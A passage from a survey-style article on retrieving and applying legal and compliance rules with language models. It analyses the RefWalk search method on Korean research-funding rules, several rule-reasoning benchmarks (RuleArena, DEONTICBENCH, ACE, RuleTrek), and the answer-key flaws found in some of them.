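| L2 | A condition, or at least two references | 81 | 2.2 | 0% |
| L3 | References to another document or outside law, at least four references, parallel rules for four types of institution, or at least three complications | 45 | 5.7 | 56% |
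| L4 | A condition combined with another document, a penalty, several types of institution, or at least three complications | 57 | 6.1 | 67% |

Ju and Lee wanted to vary the type of question independently of its level, so that a low score at L4 would reflect only the structure of the rules. They only partly succeeded, because all 26 generated questions about exceptions ended up at L2 and all 53 with several complications ended up at L3 or L4. The levels therefore differ in question type as well as in the number of links between provisions.

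Four fixed rules determine the governing set:

- The subject of the question decides the main document. This is usually the Cost-Use Standards, but tax questions, for example, go to the VAT Act.
- If government-funded institutes, universities, other non-profit bodies and companies have parallel articles, the set includes all of them, along with any provisions that these articles apply by reference.
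- A question that turns on exceptions also gets Article 73 of the Standards, the list of changes that need prior approval.
- A question about penalties also gets Article 26 of the Enforcement Decree, on settling accounts, and Article 83 of the Standards, on disqualification.

Anyone who applies these rules to the same question should arrive at the same set, which is not true of expert judgement. But the rules can leave out a useful article. One published L2 question closely resembles the university's question about its German partner: does a change in spending on an overseas partner need approval or some other procedure, and does the same apply if the exchange rate moves? Its governing set contains Articles 28 and 73 but not Article 74, which covers the approval procedure, even though the question is partly about procedure.

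Four practitioners in research administration reviewed a sample of 60 questions, including 13 official ones that they could not tell apart from the rest. They rated the generated questions about as realistic as the official ones, at averages of 4.67 and 4.71 out of 5, and agreed with the assigned level 89 percent of the time. No two reviewers agreed that a provision was missing for any question. A realistic-sounding question can still make little sense, as in the L2 example, where the budget runs short because the foreign currency has lost value against the won. That would normally make payments abroad cheaper.

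### From a question to ten articles

RefWalk searches with two small models from 2025, an embedding model and a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters each. Ju and Lee chose small ones so that any improvement would come from the design of the search. The program works in six steps:

1. A language model picks out the topic of the question and four kinds of condition: who is acting, when, how much is involved, and any other relevant circumstances. If someone asks whether buying a GPU for 30 million won or more needs prior approval, the topic is prior approval for equipment purchases. The amount is 30 million won or more and the time is before the purchase. The buyer is "unspecified".
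2. The program writes three queries. The narrow query is the original question, the wide query contains only the topic and conditions, and the middle query combines the two.
3. An embedding search with the middle query finds 50 candidate articles.
4. Starting from up to ten of these, the program follows citations and delegations one step through the graph. A linked article receives 70 percent of the score of the article that led to it. If several articles lead to it, it keeps the highest of these scores.
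5. The reranker compares the candidates with each of the three queries, which produces three rankings.
6. The program scores each article by its best position in any ranking and multiplies the score by 0.7 if the text comes from the manual. The ten articles with the highest scores go to the model that writes the answer.

RefWalk follows only one link from each starting article, but the governing sets at L3 and L4 are on average 3.2 links deep. It can still reach a distant article if the embedding search has already found an article one link away from it.

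The score in the last step, before the reduction for the manual, is

score = the largest value of 1 ÷ (k + rank) across the three rankings, with k = 60.

A more common method adds the three fractions together. The choice can reverse the order of two articles:

| Ranks for the three queries | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 30 and 40 | 1/61 = 0.0164 | 1/61 + 1/90 + 1/100 = 0.0375 |
| 10, 10 and 10 | 1/70 = 0.0143 | 3/70 = 0.0429 |

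When each article is ranked by its maximum score across the three queries, an article that matches one query very well ranks above an article that matches all three fairly well. This should help find provisions that don't resemble the original question, such as a general rule on accounts that only the wide query picks up. But a single misleading query can push an irrelevant article to the top.

The maximum gave a recall of 0.638 in the first ten results, compared with 0.629 for the sum. All of that advantage came from L3, where recall was 0.440 with the maximum and 0.362 with the sum. The sum did slightly better at the other three levels. L3 has only 45 questions, so the difference there equals finding every provision instead of none for three or four of them. Ju and Lee attribute the result to the strong signal that one query can provide. This is plausible, but they compared the two formulas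 on the same questions they used for the final scores.

The value of k affects the order only through the reduction for the manual, because the program keeps only each article's largest fraction, which always comes from its best single rank. With k = 60, a manual passage that ranks first for some query scores 0.7/61 = 0.0115. This puts it behind every other article with a best rank of 27 or better, so it will hardly ever make the top ten. Ju and Lee describe the reduction as a soft tie-break that still lets a strongly matching manual passage through, but at this setting it comes close to excluding the manual. Recall was the same for every tested value of k from 30 to 200 and fell by 0.3 points at k = 10, where the reduction is milder. Nearly excluding the manual may do little harm on RegOps-Bench, since the manual does not appear in any of the four rules for governing sets. An office that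 needs the right form or a step-by-step procedure would probably want a weaker reduction.

### Many provisions found, few complete sets

The table compares RefWalk with other methods. LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 are general-purpose methods that have a language model build a graph from the text, and PIKE-RAG is a general method for specialised documents. Full coverage is the share of questions for which the first ten results include the whole governing set. The last column gives results for the 100 questions on the American HIPAA rules.

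| Method | Korean rules: recall | Korean rules: full coverage | HIPAA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.426 | 29.9% | 0.97 |
| LightRAG | 0.453 | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| PIKE-RAG | 0.546 | 37.2% | 0.97 |
| Embedding search | 0.559 | 38.5% | 0.90 |
| The same with a reranker | 0.579 | 39.0% | 0.94 |
| The same with a reranker and links | 0.606 | 43.3% | 0.94 |
| RefWalk | 0.638 | 45.9% | 0.99 |

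Following links raised the number of complete sets from 90 to 100 out of 231. The rest of RefWalk, mainly the extracted topic and the three queries, added another six. The search takes about four seconds per question, while embedding search alone takes a fraction of a second. Writing the answer takes longer than four seconds, so the delay should not matter much to an office.

These averages hide a steep fall from one level to the next:

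| Level | RefWalk: recall | RefWalk: complete sets | Embedding search: complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.906 | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 41 of 48 (85.4%) |
| L2 | 0.733 | 48 of 81 (59.3%) | 39 of 81 (48.1%) |
| L3 | 0.440 | 9 of 45 (20.0%) | 6 of 45 (13.3%) |
| L4 | 0.434 | 6 of 57 (10.5%) | 3 of 57 (5.3%) |

RefWalk increases the number of complete sets at L4, but only from three to six. It completes 17 more sets than embedding search overall, and 11 of those are at L1 and L2, where all the provisions are in a single document. So most of the improvement is on questions that don't require moving between documents, although that problem motivated the design.

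Complete sets are rare because a single missing article makes a set incomplete. A search that found each article with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would find all six articles of a typical L4 set only 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶ = 0.53). To complete nine sets in ten, it would have to find each article more than 98 percent of the time. With RefWalk's actual recall at L4, the same calculation gives less than 1 percent. RefWalk's actual share of complete sets is higher because some sets are smaller than average and misses tend to fall on the same questions.

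An answer can be correct even when the set of articles behind it is incomplete. In one of the published L4 examples, an institution wants to increase the budget for work outsourced to a university and a laboratory abroad, and asks how to transfer the money and keep evidence. RefWalk's answer cites only two of the five articles in the reference set, Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree and Article 28 of the Standards, but it correctly explains the approval, the accounts and the evidence. It leaves out Articles 12, 13 and 27 of the Standards. Ju and Lee describe these as surrounding context, but Article 27 covers commissioned research and may well apply to the outsourced work, though someone who knows the rules would have to check. The reference set also omits Article 73, although the increase needs approval and the model's answer mentions that article.

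### Links in other bodies of law

Ju and Lee designed both the search and the test, and they defined the governing sets partly from the links that RefWalk follows. Results from other teams are therefore a useful check on whether following links helps.

The closest comparison is with the questions that the public sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Chae and colleagues took the governing provisions from the agency's own replies, so their answer key does not depend on a graph. In their method, each provision that the search finds passes part of its score to the provisions it cites. The bonus is smaller if the first provision cites many others, or if the cited provision is one that everything refers to, such as the opening article of a law. The program then combines the bonus b with the provision's own similarity score s:

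final score = s + β × b × (1 − s)

The weight β controls how much the links count. If β × b is 0.2, a provision with a similarity score of 0.3 rises to 0.44, while one with 0.9 rises only to 0.92. The formula mainly raises the scores of provisions that don't resemble the question. One such provision is the method for measuring floor area, which a question about a "windowless" storey leads to only through the definition that cites it.

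Recall in the first ten results rose from 0.487 to 0.533 with one embedding model and from 0.538 to 0.547 with a better one. The first gain is a little larger than the gain from links in the Korean research rules, and the second is much smaller. Links to provisions that the law cites also led to a needed provision far more often (a hit rate of 0.156) than links to the most similar provisions (0.041).

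Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026), in *TUSI*, report a larger gain on questions that clients had asked Iranian lawyers. They collected 1,999 questions and tested the search on a held-out portion. Each answer relies on one to three articles from a collection of 7,261. The search finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, then adds everything one link away, including expert commentary and binding Supreme Court rulings. This raised recall in the first five results by up to 8 percentage points, to 0.412 with the best embedding model. Recall fell slightly when the method started from keyword search instead. Some of the gain may come from returning more text, because the method adds every linked passage.

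The answers improved less. On multiple-choice questions from the Iranian bar exam, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, scored 33.0 percent without search, 36.8 percent with ordinary search and 37.7 percent with links. Even if the test used all of the roughly 500 exam questions, the links added only four or five correct answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer model, scored 57.5 percent without search.

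Siddig, Tugeev and Georges (2026), in *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph*, tried to account for the extra text that following citations adds. They used the facts of 12,037 cases from Germany's Federal Court of Justice as questions and the provisions cited in the judgments as answers, and measured the share of citations found per 1,000 words of passage length. With single sentences as passages, following citations raised this figure from 2.28 to 2.40, but when they also counted the added text, every form of expansion scored lower than no expansion.

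That measure is harsh for compliance work. In one variant in the study, the search found single paragraphs and then added the whole section around each. This increased the share of citations found from about 10 to 15 percent, while the average passage grew from 71 to 415 words. An office would accept a few hundred extra words to avoid missing a rule. The study also contains no links between different codes, so it cannot show how well links work across documents. It does show that using links has a drawback, which matters most when a model receives a fixed number of articles, as in RefWalk, where each article added through a link displaces another from the list of ten.

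Following links seems to improve recall a little in most collections, usually by one to eight points. None of these experiments combined a large search model with links across several tiers, and links may add less when the search model is better, as happened with the fire questions.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

On the HIPAA rules, nearly all of the same methods found more than 90 percent of the provisions. LightRAG found all of them, although it was one of the weakest methods on the Korean rules. Ju and Lee conclude that existing systems have little room to improve on rules with a flat structure, and that harder tests such as theirs are needed.

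The difference probably lies more in the questions than in the rules. Ju and Lee built the HIPAA test with the procedure of Guliani and colleagues, who had a small model write 100 questions from about 30 sections. Their prompt required every question to be "directly and fully answerable from the passage alone", which rules out any question that needs provisions from two different places. One sample question is about who may not disclose health information "except as permitted or required by this subpart". Answering it only requires naming the organisations that the rule covers, but a hospital that wanted to know whether it could disclose a particular record would have to follow that phrase to the other sections.

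The fairest comparison with HIPAA is L1, where the Korean questions also need about one article. Embedding search found all the needed articles for 85 percent of them, close to its recall of 0.90 on HIPAA. When one provision is enough, the Korean rules are only slightly harder to search than the American ones. A test of HIPAA questions that depend on several sections might well show a similar fall.

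The choice of test questions can even reverse the ranking of the methods. On the Vietnamese health regulations, Nguyen and colleagues measured recall in the first five results at 0.80 for HippoRAG 2, 0.73 for LightRAG and 0.32 for embedding search. On the Korean rules, embedding search beat both. The studies used different embedding models and settings, but the kind of link between passages in each test is a likely reason for the reversal. LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 connect passages through the people, things and relations they mention. The Vietnamese questions combine passages that a program had grouped by similar meaning, so those passages probably mention many of the same things. In the Korean rules, the link is often a formal reference between articles that share few specific terms, while terms such as "research institution" occur in too many articles to show which ones belong together.

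*CRAwLeR*, a thesis from the IT University of Copenhagen, shows how to check whether a question depends on a reference, using questions about Danish and Polish law. In a typical example, one passage entitles the police to reimbursement of their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", and paragraph 4(1) covers officers who fail to complete training through their own fault. Someone who asks whose costs qualify for reimbursement in that situation needs the first passage, but that passage doesn't mention training. The thesis dropped questions that an ordinary search could already answer. In a manual review, about 80 percent of the remaining questions were sound.

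In the thesis's best method, a language model reads the whole document beforehand and adds a short explanation to each passage, for example that paragraph 4(1) is about unfinished training. The method does not follow links when a question comes in. Its recall in the first ten results was 0.55 for Danish and 0.59 for Polish. Even when it found the right passage, the passage that explained the reference often ranked above it. These scores don't represent legal questions in general, because the filter had removed the easier ones.

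### Practitioners' questions and generated questions

RegOps-Bench contains both kinds of question, so it allows a direct check of whether the fall from L1 to L4 is real. Ju and Lee generated final answers with Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from 2026, and compared their quality between the two groups. Citation F1 is the F1 score for the articles an answer cites.

| Level | Official questions | Articles needed | Citation F1 | Generated questions | Articles needed | Citation F1 |
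|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.473 | 38 | 1.3 | 0.873 |
| L2 | 26 | 1.7 | 0.563 | 55 | 2.4 | 0.716 |
| L3 | 9 | 2.9 | 0.519 | 36 | 6.4 | 0.290 |
| L4 | 11 | 3.6 | 0.532 | 46 | 6.7 | 0.303 |

The overall averages are almost equal, at 0.534 for the official questions and 0.554 for the generated ones. But from L1 to L4, scores on the generated questions fall from 0.87 to 0.30, while scores on the official questions stay at around 0.5.

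The gap between the two groups at L3 and L4 could partly be luck, since there are only 20 official questions at those levels. Ju and Lee don't report how much scores vary between questions. If the standard deviation is about 0.35, which seems realistic for a score between 0 and 1, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. That is unlikely to be pure chance, though the gap's size remains uncertain.

The size of the governing sets is part of the explanation. Suppose an answer cites two articles, both correct. Its F1 is 0.80 if the governing set has three articles, but 0.50 if the set has six. At L3 and L4, the generated questions have about twice as many governing articles as the official ones.

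Some of those articles are unnecessary. In the reviewers' sample, at least two of the four practitioners agreed that the set contained surplus provisions for 12 of the 47 generated questions (25.5 percent) and for none of the 13 official questions. At the same rate, about 45 of the 175 generated questions would have surplus provisions. If all 45 were at L3 or L4, and removing the surplus gave RefWalk a complete set for every one of them, its complete sets at these levels would rise from 15 of 102 to 60 of 102, or 59 percent, which is about its score at L2. The true effect must be much smaller, because RefWalk misses more than half of the listed provisions at these levels, and the missed provisions can't all be surplus. Unnecessary provisions therefore explain only part of the collapse.

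Other sets are large because of a convention that reviewers might accept. In a published L3 example, someone at an unnamed institution wants to know the maximum staff bonus, and the governing set contains the articles for all four types of institution. Ju and Lee argue that a system has to cover every possibility when the question leaves out a relevant fact, and for a public help desk this is right. But a company's own compliance office needs only Article 69 of the Standards, because it already knows that it works for a company. A search that returned just this article would get a recall of 0.25 and count as incomplete. The same convention can move a question up to L3, since parallel rules for four types of institution are one of the conditions for that level. A system could avoid much of this difficulty by first asking for the type of institution.

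The low scores on the easiest official questions suggest a different problem. At L1, where questions need little more than one article, the answers reached an F1 of 0.87 on generated questions but only 0.47 on official ones. There are only ten official questions at this level, but the scores are probably lower because, as with the fire questions, people used their own words instead of the wording of the rules.

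The fall from 90 to 10 percent therefore poorly predicts how RefWalk would do on an office's real questions. The generated questions probably make single provisions look too easy to find and large sets look too common. Only 7 of the 56 official questions cross from one document to another, compared with 56 of the 175 generated ones. Large governing sets do exist, as the German exam solutions with their 52 provisions show, and a search that returns ten articles will miss parts of them. But in the two collections where people wrote all the questions, most answers needed only one to three provisions, and search still missed nearly half of the provisions for the fire questions and more than half for the Iranian ones, even with links. For many offices, matching everyday wording to legal wording may be a more urgent problem than following longer chains of citations.

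## Combining obligations, conditions and numeric thresholds

After the search, the model still has to read the provisions together and apply their conditions and numbers to the facts. Ju and Lee tested this step separately by giving the model exactly the articles that govern each question, and its answers improved only a little.

### Giving the model exactly the right articles

The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B on the Korean research questions. A judge model compared the claims in each answer with those in a reference answer. A claim earned full credit for a full match and half credit if it made the main point but left out a condition, an exception or the scope of a number. Claim F1 is the F1 score calculated from these credits.

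In free text, the model writes its answer and lists its citations at the end, while in RefWalk's format it puts each claim under the article that supports it. Ju and Lee also repeated the test with distractors, articles one citation away from the right ones, giving the model ten articles in all. Scores are out of 100.

| Articles given to the model | Format | Claim F1 | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
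|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten found by search | Free text | 37.7 | 52.3 | 46.7 |
| Ten found by search | RefWalk | 41.1 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| Exactly the right ones | Free text | 44.0 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| Exactly the right ones | RefWalk | 44.9 | 99.6 | 76.0 |
| The right ones and distractors | Free text | 40.9 | 82.3 | 70.3 |
| The right ones and distractors | RefWalk | 43.1 | 85.2 | 67.4 |

Perfect search raised claim F1 by 3.8 points in RefWalk's format and by 6.3 points in free text. Adding distractors cut each gain by about half. It harmed the citations more, with about one in six pointing to an article that does not govern the question. Even without distractors, the model cited only about 60 to 70 percent of the articles it had, judging by the citation scores.

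Claims can earn partial credit, so a claim F1 of 45 does not mean that more than half of the answers were wrong. RefWalk's format reached a precision of 50 with the right articles, which could mean that half of the claims were fully right and the rest earned no credit, or that every claim was right except for a missing condition. The scoring method allows high scores, since the same model reached 73.9 on the HIPAA questions, most of which need only one passage.

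The reference answers probably account for part of the gap. Some of the governing sets contain surplus articles, and a model that rightly leaves them out covers fewer of the expected claims. With RefWalk's search, answers to the funding agency's official questions scored 33.1 and answers to the generated questions scored 43.6, although the official questions need fewer articles. Even at the lowest difficulty level, where the answer needs little more than one article and the search usually finds it, claim F1 was only 49.3, which difficulty in combining articles cannot explain. That difficulty may explain part of the further drop to 29.1 and 33.0 at the two highest levels, where the search also misses more articles.

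Ju and Lee also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Reasoning might have helped, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, did not do much better, scoring 41.7 in both formats with ten retrieved articles. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a frontier model that reasons first and is given exactly the right articles.

A high-scoring answer can also contain a mistake. In the question about an overseas partner, a budget shortfall is attributed to a weaker foreign currency. The model's published answer, that the exchange-rate exception applies and no approval is necessary, has a claim F1 of 89 and perfect citations. But a weaker foreign currency would not cause the shortfall, so the team may well need approval. The model quoted the exception correctly but did not check whether the facts fit it.

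### Ten percent of which amount

The published question about the cap on staff bonuses comes from an institution that has indirect costs left over but does not state its type. The cap is 10 percent of the project's indirect costs for companies and 10 percent of the institution's annual indirect costs for everyone else, including universities.

Suppose the institution has total indirect costs of 5 billion won this year, of which 60 million belong to the project. A university may pay up to 500 million won in bonuses across the whole university, while a company may pay up to 6 million won for this project. A company that used the university's base could overspend by 494 million won and have to repay the money. A university that used the company's base would think its limit was 6 million won. Someone could also misread the question and take 10 percent of the leftover money, which would give a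 limit of 2 million won if 20 million remained.

All three wrong answers contain the correct percentage, and any of them could cite the correct article. The judge would probably give half credit to an answer that said only "10 percent" and omitted the scope, although nobody could calculate a bonus from it.

The articles for all four types of institution are in the same document, so the difficulty does not come from moving between tiers. RefWalk handled this question well, finding all four articles and explaining both limits.

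### Small errors in long calculations

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) measures separately whether a model picks the right rules, applies each one correctly and reaches the right result. It has 95 rules and 816 problems about airline baggage fees, US income tax and NBA player transactions. The table shows three results from models of that time that were each given one worked example.

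| Model and task | Needed rules it used | Rules it applied correctly | Problems it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B, simplest tax returns | 100% | 93% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardest baggage problems | 72% | 97% | 11% |
| o1-preview, hardest baggage problems | 93% | 96% | 46% |

Qwen used every rule it needed on the tax returns and applied 93 percent of them correctly, but got only 17 percent of the results right. Errors add up over a long calculation. If each step is independently right 93.1 percent of the time, a 25-step calculation is right about 17 percent of the time (0.931²⁵ ≈ 0.17).

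The NBA problems are closer to ordinary compliance work, because the model has to say whether a deal is allowed and, if not, which team broke the rules. Many of the 54 rules are similar and differ only in when they apply. Without an example, o1-preview used half of the needed rules on the simplest problems and 42 percent on the hardest, and it solved 24 percent of the hardest problems. Unlike a tax form, which shows which line comes next, the NBA problems include nothing to show a model that it has overlooked a rule.

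### Tax, baggage, housing and immigration cases

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, April 2026) extended this work to 6,232 tasks, again with all the rules supplied. Its baggage problems come from RuleArena, and its tax cases come from SARA, an older collection based on a simplified part of the American tax code. The other tasks cover state housing law and the outcomes of immigration appeals.

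One of the SARA cases shows how much a single figure can depend on. Alice's husband died in February 2016, and she keeps a home for their son, who was born in 2000. In 2017 she had an income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The calculation has four steps:

1. Her husband died less than two years before the tax year and she supports a child, so she may use the rates for married couples.
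2. Deductions and exemptions of $10,000 reduce her taxable income to $226,422.
3. The tax is $35,928.50 on the first $140,000 and 36 percent of the rest, which makes $67,040.42.
4. As an employer, she also owes 6 percent of the wages, or $1,804.32.

The total is $68,844.74. The benchmark accepts answers within a dollar of $68,844, so a model that misreads the date of death or leaves out the farm workers gets no credit.

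Models could answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Some of the program-writing runs included worked examples. A program that did not run counted as a wrong answer. The table shows the best results on a hard subset of each domain. The scores for tax amounts and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers, and the scores for the other three are averages of the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

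| Domain | All tasks | Hard tasks | Best direct answers | Best Prolog programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 100 | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 45.8 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Tax, whether a claim follows | 276 | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Baggage fees | 300 | 80 | 47.0 (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 95.5 (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| Housing law | 5,314 | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |
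| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |

All of these models date from 2025. GPT-5.2-Codex specialises in programming. Among the eight general-purpose models, o3 scored highest on tax amounts (44.4) and baggage fees (90.8), using programs for both. The subsets are small, and the margin of error on tax amounts is about 15 points either way, so the table does not show that programs beat direct answers on tax amounts. On baggage fees, the advantage of programs is far too large to be chance.

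That advantage depended on the worked examples. Without them, o3's programs got 18.5 percent of the baggage fees right. One published case suggests a reason. A Business Class passenger with a $186 ticket checks four bags. Two are free, the third costs $150 and the fourth $200. Three of the bags are oversized and add $200 each. The smallest bag adds $30 if it travels free and $100 otherwise, because the weight limit is stricter for paid bags. The total, including the ticket, is $1,166 if the smallest bag travels free and $1,236 if it does not.

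The expected answer is $1,166 because the reference program tries every choice of free bags and picks the cheapest. Xiao and Cai (2026) point out in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* that RuleArena's baggage task never says to minimize the total fee. A model that counted the first two bags on the list as free would get $1,236 and be marked wrong. Worked examples can teach a model the unstated convention, which probably explains part of the jump from 18.5 to 90.8. Compliance staff often have unwritten conventions like this, and a model needs them as well as the rules.

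### How the hard questions were chosen

To find hard tasks, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two programs for every task. They marked a task as potentially hard if at least one of the six programs failed. Reviewers then removed unclear cases, and some of the remaining hard tasks went into the training data instead of the test.

The low scores therefore do not show how often a model would fail on an ordinary tax return. A single failure is also weak evidence that a task is difficult. If each program had a 90 percent chance of success, about 47 percent of tasks would still produce at least one failure. The selection was based only on programs, so it may make programs look worse than direct answers. The subset also puts the three models used for selection at a disadvantage, because it contains only tasks that at least one of them failed.

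The housing scores should be read with caution. The best model scored 46.8, while random guessing would score about 50 if yes and no were equally common. Choosing questions because models failed them can push scores this low, but so can doubtful answers in the key. One published question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The supplied statute gives jurisdiction to both district and municipal courts, and allows cases to start in municipal court where no district court operates. The expected answer is "yes", but a lawyer might well say "usually not" or "only in some places", and a yes-or-no test doesn't allow either answer.

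### Wrong rules, wrong facts and wrong numbers

Dou and colleagues also examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. They compared the models' programs with the reference programs and sorted the errors into four types. The table covers programs that the models wrote without worked examples.

| Domain | Wrong rule | Wrong fact | Wrong number | Programming error |
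|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | 0% |
| Tax, whether a claim follows | 47% | 42% | 12% | 0% |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |

A wrong rule here means the model used the wrong section or fee schedule even though the right one was in its prompt. This was the main problem in housing and immigration law. The statutes in the hard housing tasks average only 588 tokens, about the length of a long article in the Korean rules, so the models had little text to search. They more likely misread how the provisions relate to each other, or gave answers that differed from a debatable answer key.

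In the cases about tax amounts, the most common error was applying the right rule to the wrong facts, for example by giving a taxpayer the wrong filing status or overlooking a dependent. A model would make the same kind of error with the bonus cap if it mistook a university for a company. Asking the user to confirm such facts would catch some of these errors.

Baggage fees were the only domain where most errors were wrong numbers, and all of them were once the models had seen examples. Wrong numbers include failures to find the cheapest choice of free bags, so some may reflect reasonable readings of an incomplete rule. Each domain's percentages come from a few dozen cases at most, and they describe errors in programs, so direct answers may fail in different ways.

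Two errors can also cancel out. In one SARA case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows exemptions of $2,000 each for the taxpayer and every dependent. Xiao and Cai found that the reference program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice, so the total is still $4,000 and a check of the final amount passes. If Bob stopped being a dependent, the program would allow Alice nothing, when she should still get her own $2,000. An office that tests a system on past cases should change one fact at a time and check that the result changes correctly.

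### Contract clauses that depend on each other

Contracts also combine duties, conditions and deadlines. *COMPACT* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who must deliver within 14 days of an order and a buyer who must inspect the goods within 7 days of delivery. If the buyer orders on 1 March and the goods arrive on 10 March, the inspection is due by 17 March. Adding both periods to the order date would incorrectly give 22 March.

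Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu used such dependencies to build ACE, a test with 4,700 scenarios from 633 contracts. GPT-4o extracted who must do what and by when, and linked clauses that define, limit, follow or contradict each other. It then wrote short stories about companies acting under groups of linked clauses. Some describe lawful conduct that looks suspicious, and others describe a breach with a plausible excuse. In the rest, the clauses do not apply to the events. The tested model receives the relevant clauses and must answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable".

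Five small models from 2024, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, got 34 to 57 percent right. After Singh and colleagues trained them on step-by-step explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, the models scored 74 to 79 percent, a gain of 22 to 43 points.

Singh and colleagues conclude that reasoning over several clauses is a fundamental challenge for state-of-the-art models, but they tested none of the large models of the time. The model that improved most, Llama-3.1-8B, also barely distinguished the cases before training. It scored 34.5 percent, exactly the score for answering "compliant" every time, and its very low F1 is consistent with giving nearly the same answer throughout. Much of its improvement may have come from learning to use all three labels.

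It is also unclear whether the links between clauses made the test hard. Before training, the same five models scored higher on ACE (44 percent on average) than on ContractNLI (38 percent), an older test that Singh and colleagues criticise for treating clauses in isolation. A legal expert who checked 50 scenarios agreed with 92 percent of the labels. The disputed labels mostly involved ambiguous wording or conflicting requirements, so the answer key is least reliable for the kind of case the test was meant to add.

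The training carried over only partly to other rules. Qwen-7B, the best of the untrained models, improved by 2.7 points on questions about the EU AI Act and by 1.3 on HIPAA, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse on both. Training also helped only partly with calculation. When Dou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on their tasks, its best score on baggage fees rose from 16 to 60 percent, but it never reached 10 percent on the hard tax amounts. A small trained model may be worthwhile for a company that checks thousands of similar contracts, but these results give no reason to expect it to work out a threshold correctly.

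### What newer models can do

Scores from the second half of 2026 are much higher on the older calculation tests. Xiao and Cai tested three models on RuleArena's 300 tax problems after correcting an error in the answer key. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The reference program had left out that instruction, so in one case it calculated a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. The correction changed 27 of the 300 answers.

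With the corrected key, GPT-6 Luna solved 261 problems (87 percent), Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 224 (75 percent) and Gemma 4 31B solved 220 (73 percent). Two years earlier, Qwen-2.5 72B, which is more than twice Gemma's size, had solved at most 17 percent of even the simplest returns.

The same three models got between 87 and 91 of 96 SARA tax amounts right in another version of that test, after Xiao and Cai repaired its scoring program. The original program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and accepted only eight or nine answers from each model. But this version of the test accepts any amount within about 10 percent of the correct one. In Alice's case, if a model left out the tax on her farm workers' wages, its answer would be only 2.6 percent too low and would pass. The scores show that these models usually apply the main rules, but give little evidence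 of whether they apply the smaller ones.

A wrong intermediate figure can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Xiao and Cai gave the three models 69 bankruptcy cases and had them work out how much creditors could take from a married couple's property. All three solved every case from the rules and facts alone. The researchers then added intermediate results from an existing benchmark, some of which counted an exemption once even though each spouse could claim it. With these results added, Haiku solved 50 cases, Luna 66 and Gemma 65. A compliance system that extracts thresholds in advance and passes them to the model runs the same risk, so it should also supply the original wording.

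Results are much weaker when the facts are spread over many files. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in October 2026 on 240 cases made up of spreadsheets, logs, forms and messages. GPT-6 Astra wrote the cases, and experts checked and corrected them. In one version of the test, the models received a verified list of the necessary rules and their dependencies. They could open the files and run code. A wrong answer scored zero, and a judge model gave a right answer up to 100 points for its reasoning.

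| Domain | Average number of rules | GPT-6.1 Sol | Range for all 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 86.4 | 36.5 to 92.3 |
| Games | 5.6 | 69.2 | 57.3 to 69.2 |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 68.0 | 42.3 to 68.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 56.8 | 24.7 to 56.8 |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 43.1 | 18.5 to 43.1 |
| PostgreSQL, a database program | 13.9 | 25.2 | 11.6 to 31.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best average, 60.4, when given the verified list. It scored 55.3 when it had to find the rules in the original documents itself. This five-point difference is about as small as the gain from perfect search on the Korean questions. The effect varied widely by domain. The list raised the model's procurement score from 26.9 to 43.1 but made almost no difference in tax or PostgreSQL.

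Yuan and colleagues show that scores fall as cases involve more rules. When the models had to find the rules themselves, the average score dropped from 76.5 for cases with at most three rules to 23.6 for those with 14 or more. But tax cases have more rules than procurement cases and much higher scores, so the number of rules does not fully explain the results. Models have probably seen far more worked examples of American tax than of the procurement rules, which come from a technical standard for publishing contract data. A good result on tax is therefore not evidence that a model can handle an office's own, less familiar rules.

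Models also scored consistently low on rules with exceptions in the *RuleWeaver* test (August 2026), though most of them ran without their reasoning modes. Models can also make mistakes when applying one rule changes the facts for the next. In one of RuleTrek's game cases, a protective spell works once and then disappears. GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of this, while Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule but treated the spell as still active and got every later step wrong. A compliance system could make the same mistake with a one-time exemption or a yearly allowance that the organisation has already used.

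## Translating rules into executable code

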